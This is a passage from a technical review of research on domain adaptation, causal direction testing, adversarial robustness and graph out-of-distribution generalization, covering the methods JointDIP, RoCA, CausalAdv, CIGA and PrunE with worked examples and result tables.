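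$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j$$

where w_j is the ratio of class j's target share to its source share. Solving for w gives the weights for retraining. In the binary example under label shift, a classifier that simply predicts Y = X gives 0.68 = 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₀ and 0.32 = 0.1w₁ + 0.4w₀. The solution is w₁ = 1.6 and w₀ = 0.4, the same weights as in the 2013 method.

A theorem bounds the target error of the resulting classifier by the sum of its weighted source error, the error in the estimated weights, and the largest difference between the source and target class distributions of its representation. The last term cannot be observed, so the bound makes the assumption explicit but cannot be used to confirm it.

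The correction helped most in a simulation where the share of class 1 fell from 50% in the sources to 10% in the target. Weighting raised CIP's accuracy from 75.7% to 90.4%. Weights estimated from an ordinary ERM classifier did not help, and accuracy was 54.1% with great variation between runs. In a second simulation, where every feature shifted and no invariant components existed, adding the weighting lowered DIP's accuracy from 87.6% to 54.3%. On CelebA with changed class proportions, weighting raised the accuracy of CIP and DIP by about two points or less.

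### Label-flipping features

The other two uses address a failure of DIP, which matches overall feature distributions while ignoring the label. Wu and colleagues call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with some class has opposite signs in the source and target, and the class swap is an extreme case of this.

They built such a feature into MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0–4) from high digits (5–9). In three of the five source domains, a white bar appeared in the corner of 90% of the images of high digits and 10% of the images of low digits. These percentages were reversed in the other two sources and the target. The two classes are about equally common, so about half the images in every domain have a bar, and matching the overall distributions does not lead a model to ignore it. Comparing the distributions within each class does reveal the problem,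 because the bar's frequency in each class differs between sources.

An invariant classifier can therefore serve as a check on other methods. Let h be any classifier and h_inv one built on invariant components, and suppose that the class proportions do not change. Then h_inv has the same error rate in both domains. In each domain, the rate at which h and h_inv disagree differs from the error rate of h by at most the error rate of h_inv. Combining these facts gives

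$$R^T(h) \ge R^S(h) + \left[D^T - D^S\right] - 2R^S(h_{inv})$$

where R is an error rate and D the rate of disagreement. Everything on the right can be estimated without target labels. Suppose h is wrong on 2% of source examples and h_inv on 5%, and they disagree on 6% of source examples but 40% of target examples. Then h must be wrong on at least 2 + 34 − 10 = 26% of the target.

On the MNIST data with the white bar, where CIP was accurate on the sources, this bound closely matched DIP's actual performance. It was too loose to be useful in a simulation where CIP was only about 80% accurate. Restricting the comparison to examples where CIP was confident tightened the bound, which then showed that DIP did worse than chance on those examples in some settings. The check still depends on h_inv being invariant in the target, so a large disagreement could also mean that h_inv has failed.

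JointDIP, the third use, builds the check into training. It matches the joint distribution of a representation φ(X) and the invariant components between a source and the target, rather than the distribution of φ(X) alone. The invariant components stand in for the missing target labels. Suppose high values of a feature go with high values of the invariant component in the source but with low values in the target. Even if the feature has the same distribution in both domains, its joint distribution with the invariant component differs, so JointDIP rejects the feature. Wu and colleagues prove that this rules out label flipping for linear representations if the classes are equally common, the matching is exact, and the invariant components have a different mean in each class. Unlike CIP, JointDIP can keep a feature that varies among the sources, provided it behaves the same way in the target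 and the source used for matching. It was the method that could use colour in the CelebA experiment.

The table gives target accuracies in percent. The DomainNet row averages the published results for the six targets.

| Dataset | ERM | CIP | DIP | JointDIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with label-flipping features | 75.3 | 81.8 | 34.5 | 85.4 |
| MNIST, rotated, with white bar | 88.7 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
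| CelebA, first setting | 77.2 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| CelebA, third setting | 89.6 | 89.7 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Camelyon17, separate unlabelled patches | 70.3 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Camelyon17, test patches without labels | 70.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| DomainNet, average | 80.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The researchers designed the data in the first four rows to contain label-flipping features. They also matched DIP and JointDIP to a source domain that resembled the target in other respects, which makes DIP more likely to fail and gives JointDIP room to improve. Even so, ERM slightly outperformed JointDIP in the third CelebA setting, where colour correlated positively with smiling in every domain.

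The natural shifts in Camelyon17 and DomainNet are a fairer test. Access to unlabelled target images clearly helped on Camelyon17, but the further gain from JointDIP was smaller than the spread between runs. The separate unlabelled patches contained far more tumour-free tissue than the test patches, which may explain why both DIP and JointDIP did better when they used the test patches instead. On DomainNet they tied on average. JointDIP was about six points better on paintings, and DIP about ten points better on infographics, though its results there varied widely. Label flipping is a danger for DIP, but these datasets do not show that it is common in practice.

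### Predicting from causes

Another independent test, by Nastl and Hardt (2024) in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, examined the broader belief that causal models are more robust. They used tabular datasets on subjects such as health, employment and education, each divided into several domains. For each task, they trained models on only the features that plausibly cause the label and compared them with models trained on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate, both in the domains they were trained on and in new ones.

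This result is only partly relevant to the work Liu coauthored on conditional invariance. The causal models Nastl and Hardt tested use causes of the label, on the theory that P(Y|X) stays fixed when X contains the right causes. Conditional invariance instead uses effects of the label and assumes that P(h(X)|Y) is fixed. In handwriting recognition, every pixel is an effect of the intended digit, so a model restricted to causes would have no inputs. Nastl and Hardt therefore did not test whether invariant effects transfer. Their result is closer to the finding about CIP that a feature can be informative enough to keep even if its relation to the label is unstable.

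Many real datasets contain both causes and effects of the label. For example, a medical record may list both the risk factors for a disease and its symptoms. In such data, P(Y|X) can change between domains because the risk factors affect the disease differently, while some symptoms still depend on the disease in the same way.

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a method for data of this kind. They no longer require a whole conditional distribution to stay fixed. Instead they split P(Y|X) into a part that is the same in every domain and a part that varies but can be estimated without labels. In their simplest example the label has two classes, 1 and 2. X₁ is a cause of the label, and X₂ is an effect of both the label and X₁. The average of X₂ for class y is g_y(X₁), and the functions g₁ and g₂ do not change between domains.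 Averaging over the two classes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T[X_2\,|\,X_1=x] = g_1(x)\,p(x) + g_2(x)\,(1-p(x))$$

where p(x) is the target probability of class 1 given X₁ = x. The left side needs only unlabelled target data, and the labelled sources supply g₁ and g₂, so one can solve for p(x) wherever g₁(x) and g₂(x) differ. This is the calculation from the binary example, 0.68 = 0.2 + 0.6p, carried out separately for each value of X₁. It allows the process that produces the label to change arbitrarily, as long as the effect X₂ keeps its mechanism.

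With L classes, the exact method needs L − 1 such effects. It must search exponentially many sets of features to find them, and it can check their stability only on the source domains. Goddard and Xiang tested their method on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a known causal structure. The task was to predict which of three brightness levels a green light was set to, and each of three ranges of brightness settings served in turn as the target. The neural version of their method was the most accurate in all three cases, while ordinary logistic regression and neural networks averaged at most about 50%. They did not compare it with CIP, JointDIP or the 2016 method, and they describe the general problem of domain adaptation with mixed causal and anticausal features as open.

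## Later work on causal direction and causal representations

The methods described so far require the user to decide whether the label causes the features. As the binary example showed, the right prediction can depend on the answer. The direction is fairly clear for handwritten digits, but less so for a million photographs of clothes from shopping sites. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to infer the direction from the data in *A Robust Method to Discover Causal or Anticausal Relation*. Liu was the corresponding author, and Gong and Kun Zhang were among the co-authors.

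### Testing the causal direction

Their test is called RoCA, short for robust causal and anticausal estimator. If the principle of independent mechanisms holds, groups that an algorithm finds in the features alone should tell us something about the labels in anticausal data, but not in causal data. The test has five steps:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts the examples into as many clusters as there are classes, using only the features.
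2. Each cluster receives a pseudo-label. The algorithm matches clusters to classes so that the pseudo-labels agree with the observed labels as often as possible.
3. RoCA flips some of the observed labels at random. Examples with larger feature values have a higher flip rate, and a flipped label is equally likely to become any of the other classes.
4. It repeats this at 20 average noise levels between 0 and 0.5, records how often the modified labels disagree with the pseudo-labels, and fits a straight line to the results.
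5. It repeats the procedure 30 times and tests whether the average slope differs from zero. If p < 0.05 the verdict is "anticausal", and otherwise it is "causal".

A two-class case shows why added noise is informative. Suppose the examples with pseudo-label 1 lie in two regions of equal size, and the noise flips 40% of the labels in region 1 and 20% in region 2. The table gives the share of these examples whose label disagrees with the pseudo-label.

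| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each region has half of each label, before noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, after noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Region 1 is all 0 and region 2 all 1, before noise | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| The same, after noise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When the labels are evenly mixed, flipping leaves them evenly mixed. When the regions are informative, the average moves. The paper prints 0.3 for the last average, which seems to be a slip, because its own Theorem 2 gives 0.4. According to that theorem, noise changes the average disagreement by

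$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{C\,r(X)}{C-1}\right)\rho(X)\right]$$

where C is the number of classes, r(X) is the probability that an example's observed label disagrees with its pseudo-label, and ρ(X) is its flip rate. In the example the bracket is −1 in region 1 and +1 in region 2, so the change is ½(−0.4) + ½(0.2) = −0.1. With a flip rate of 30% in both regions, the two effects would cancel, which is why the noise has to vary between examples. Yao and colleagues write that the change is always nonzero in anticausal data, but their formula allows such cancellation.

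They tested RoCA on 22 datasets. They ran 19 of these, two of them synthetic, once with the original labels and nine times with errors added to 10, 20 or 30% of the labels. RoCA gave the right answer in 96.2% of the runs on anticausal datasets and 51.6% of the runs on causal ones, the latter being about chance level. The best scores among ten existing causal discovery methods were 78.3% and 40.0%, respectively.

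RoCA's results on individual causal datasets are less encouraging than the average. With the original labels, it gave a clear causal verdict on only one of the five real causal datasets, a collection of chess endgames. A second was borderline at p = 0.066. On the dataset of DNA sequences and their splice sites, RoCA gave the wrong verdict with the original labels (p = 0.002). After the researchers added one kind of error to 10% of the labels, p rose to 0.77 and the verdict became correct. Random errors cannot have revealed the causal direction, so they probably hid the link between clusters and labels.

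One reason for these mistakes is that the theorem about causal data assumes not only independent mechanisms but also that the pseudo-labels are random guesses for every example. Suppose a single feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and causes the label, which is 1 whenever the feature exceeds 0.5. K-means, the clustering method RoCA uses for tabular data, would split the examples at 0.5 and reproduce the labels perfectly. Disagreement would then rise one for one with the noise, and RoCA would classify the data as anticausal. Almost any other threshold for the label would also produce a trend. Another weakness is that the significance test's 30 repetitions draw new noise but reuse the same examples, so a chance agreement between clusters and labels in a small dataset could look significant.

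The opposite mistake occurs when clustering misses structure that exists. K-means works well only if few examples lie near the boundaries between clusters, and it favours compact clusters. If two classes form concentric rings, k-means cuts across both rings and puts half of each class in each cluster. The pseudo-labels are then uninformative, the slope is zero, and the verdict is "causal" even if the label produced the rings. RoCA treats finding no slope as evidence for a causal relation, so a causal verdict is reliable only if the clustering is.

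For images, Yao and colleagues used a self-supervised clustering network instead of K-means. RoCA classed all three image collections as anticausal, with p-values that round to zero. Two of them share the same small pictures, which were collected for ten predefined classes. The third, Clothing1M, contains shopping photographs, and its true direction is unclear. An appendix to the RoCA paper describes it as causal, on the grounds that an image determines its class, while the main text counts the anticausal result as a success. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Noisy-Label Learning via Direction-Agnostic EM Formulation* (2023) also treats the label as the cause in Clothing1M. If the appendix is right, RoCA failed on the only causal image collection in the study; otherwise, the study included no causal images.

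A small medical dataset has the same ambiguity. Its features are symptoms and its label is a disease category. The researchers class it as causal because the symptoms determine the category, but RoCA classified it as anticausal in all ten versions. That would be correct if the label stood for the disease itself, which causes the symptoms, rather than for the diagnosis a doctor makes from them. Yao and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause.

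Their stated assumptions include independent mechanisms and no hidden common causes. They also require that a wrong label be equally likely to fall in any of the incorrect classes; otherwise, one has to estimate the clean labels first. When labels meet this condition, the test tolerates many errors. On the synthetic anticausal data with 45% wrong labels, the slope fell to about 0.075 but remained clearly different from zero. *Efficient and Trustworthy Causal Discovery with Latent Variables and Complex Relations* (Li and Liu, 2025) presents a separate method for data with hidden variables, which assumes that each hidden variable has enough "pure children" to be detectable from the data.

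The causal model provides RoCA with a test. Yao and colleagues suggest using its result to choose a strategy for transfer learning, but their experiments involve no shift between domains, so they do not show that this leads to a better choice.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Label-Noise Robust Domain Adaptation*, the published version of their 2017 paper, that wrong labels also interfere with matching distributions. In the binary example, if a fifth of the labels in each source class were wrong, the rates of X=1 would appear to be 0.68 and 0.32 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated target share of class 1 would be 100% instead of 80%. Their method corrects the class weights using an estimate of how often each class receives each wrong label.

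### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Such examples create a distribution shift in which an opponent chooses the target domain. *CausalAdv* (Yonggang Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) gave a causal account of adversarial examples. The paper appeared at a conference in 2022 as *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Causality*, with Liu as third author.

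The paper's causal graph divides the causes of an image X into content C, which also determines the label Y, and style S, which covers everything else, such as texture. Content and style are independent. An attacker adds a perturbation E, which depends on the image, its label and the parameters of the network under attack. Ordinary data have an E of zero. If the attacker instead chooses the E that most increases the network's loss, within a size limit, the result is what the paper calls the adversarial distribution.

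Style has no effect on the label in this graph, yet the two become associated once the image is known. Suppose content and style are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a pixel is dark if either of them is 1. Among images with a dark pixel, content is 1 with probability 2/3. If we also learn that style is 0, content must be 1, because nothing else could have darkened the pixel. If style is 1, the probability falls to 1/2. So style helps predict the label for a given image, and a network trained in the usual way can learn to rely on it.

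Yonggang Zhang and colleagues locate the vulnerability in this association. They write the prediction as a sum over styles:

$$P(Y|X)=\sum_s P(s|X)\,P(Y|X,s)$$

An imperceptible perturbation cannot change the style much, so they conclude that attacks work mainly by changing the second factor, the relation between label and style. They derive this from the graph rather than measuring it, because the style variable is unobserved.

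The account leads to a training loss with an additional part for style:

$$\mathrm{CE}(h(X{+}E),Y)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(h(X),Y)+\lambda\left[\mathrm{CE}(g(s(X{+}E)),Y)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(g(s(X)),Y)\right]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The main classifier is h, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from estimated style features s(X). The weights γ, λ and β set the importance of each term. Setting γ and λ to zero gives ordinary adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images and is known as Madry after its first author. A similar simplification, with the network's own prediction on the clean image replacing the label in the first term, gives another method, TRADES.

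The style part trains g to predict the label from style on both clean and attacked images, so that an attack changes the association between style and label less. It does not discourage the network from using style. The network obtains its style features by a linear map, chosen to make them independent of the features that h uses to predict the label. That independence holds only under assumptions about the feature distribution, including that it is Gaussian.

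The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The perturbation could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. The PGD attack improves the perturbation step by step, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. The AutoAttack results are for a larger network than the results in the other two columns.

| Accuracy, % | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
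|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 83.6 | 51.9 | 49.6 |
| Madry with style part | 80.4 | 54.4 | 51.6 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| TRADES with style part | 81.2 | 54.6 | 54.1 |

The style part raised accuracy under attack by 1 to 2.5 points but lowered Madry's accuracy on clean images by about 3 points. It also reduced a form of overfitting in which longer training makes a network less robust. By the end of training, Madry's accuracy under PGD had fallen to 46.4% without the style part, compared with 51.8% with it. An attack designed with knowledge of the new loss was hardly more successful than the standard one.

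These figures are for methods from 2021 and are mainly of historical interest. The causal model's contribution here is a term in the loss. The figures show that the new loss helped, but not that the causal explanation is right. An additional classifier trained on attacked images might improve robustness even if its inputs had little to do with style.

### Choosing parts of a graph

Liu also co-wrote work that applies causal ideas to graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges. A molecule, for example, can be treated as a graph whose nodes are atoms and edges are chemical bonds, and the task may be to predict whether it has a certain biological effect. Often a small group of atoms is responsible for the effect, while the rest of the molecule varies with how chemists collected the samples.

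In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) assume that a hidden variable C determines the label and produces one part of the graph, G_c. A second hidden variable, S, depends on the domain and produces the rest of the graph, G_s. S may also depend on C or on the label, so G_s can be a good but unreliable predictor. They propose CIGA, a method for finding G_c and predicting the label from it alone.

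Unlike the 2016 method, CIGA assumes that P(Y|C), the probability of the label given its cause, stays the same across domains. Chen and colleagues point out that matching class distributions across domains, as the 2018 domain generalization papers do, does not guarantee the best worst-case performance without further assumptions.

Domain labels are hard to obtain for graphs, so CIGA works without them and cannot directly check whether a subgraph behaves the same way in every domain. It uses the training labels instead. Two graphs with the same label should contain similar versions of G_c, even if the rest of them differs. CIGA therefore selects subgraphs that are informative about the label and share as much information as possible with those selected from other graphs of the same class. In practice, a contrastive loss pulls the representations of same-class subgraphs together and pushes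 those of different classes apart.

The first version of the method must be given the size of G_c, since without a limit it could select the whole graph. The second version also rewards leaving out a part that is informative about the label, as long as that part is less informative than the selected one. This discourages the method from selecting misleading pieces.

Under strong conditions, either version provably finds a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error across domains. The processes that turn the hidden variables into graphs must be invertible, each training domain must supply the same number of examples, and the entropy of C given the label must not exceed that of S.

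In a synthetic test, each label depended on a small motif such as a "house" or a "cycle", and in training each motif tended to occur with a particular surrounding structure. When this association was strongest, ERM reached 49.6% and the second version of CIGA 63.4%. ERM reached 88.7% when the researchers shuffled the data to remove the shift. The gain was much smaller on DrugOOD, a benchmark for drug discovery. When the test molecules had different core structures from the training molecules, the ROC-AUC was 68.9 with ERM and 69.7 with CIGA, compared with 84.7 without the shift. ROC-AUC is the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

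In *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Tianjun Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), including Liu and the first author of the CIGA paper, argue that methods like CIGA tend to lose some edges of G_c when misleading edges correlate strongly with the label. Most misleading edges, however, correlate only weakly with the label and are easier to recognize. Their method, PrunE, therefore removes weakly correlated edges and leaves the rest.

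PrunE assigns each edge a probability of being kept and adds two penalties to the ERM loss. The first penalizes any departure from a chosen share of kept edges, usually 50, 75 or 85%. The second pushes the probabilities of the lowest-ranked edges towards zero. The ERM loss favors keeping informative edges, because removing them makes the predictions worse. The method assumes that a stable subgraph determines the label up to independent noise, and that this relation is the same in every training domain.

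The paper compares both methods with ERM. The motif rows give accuracy and the HIV rows give ROC-AUC, both in percent. The HIV task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus.

| Test data | ERM | CIGA | PrunE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motifs, new surrounding structures | 68.7 | 68.7 | 91.5 |
| Motifs, new graph sizes | 51.7 | 49.1 | 66.5 |
| HIV, new core structures | 69.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| HIV, new molecule sizes | 59.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 |

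Despite its guarantee, CIGA did no better than ERM on any of these four tests. Earlier methods for domain generalization had similarly lost their advantage when tested on a common benchmark. PrunE did better than ERM on all four tests, most clearly on synthetic graphs. On real molecules its lead was between two and five points.

Both graph methods use a causal model to choose features, but in different ways. CIGA derives its loss from properties that G_c should have if the causal model is correct. PrunE uses the model mainly to justify the belief that a stable subgraph exists. Neither of PrunE's penalties compares domains or tests whether an edge is causal, and the edges that survive are those useful for ERM. If every house motif in the training data came with a hexagon, nothing in the loss would favour the house over the hexagon. Tianjun Yao and colleagues prove that the ideal selector keeps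 only the stable subgraph in expectation, but in their experiments a few misleading edges strongly correlated with the label survived pruning.
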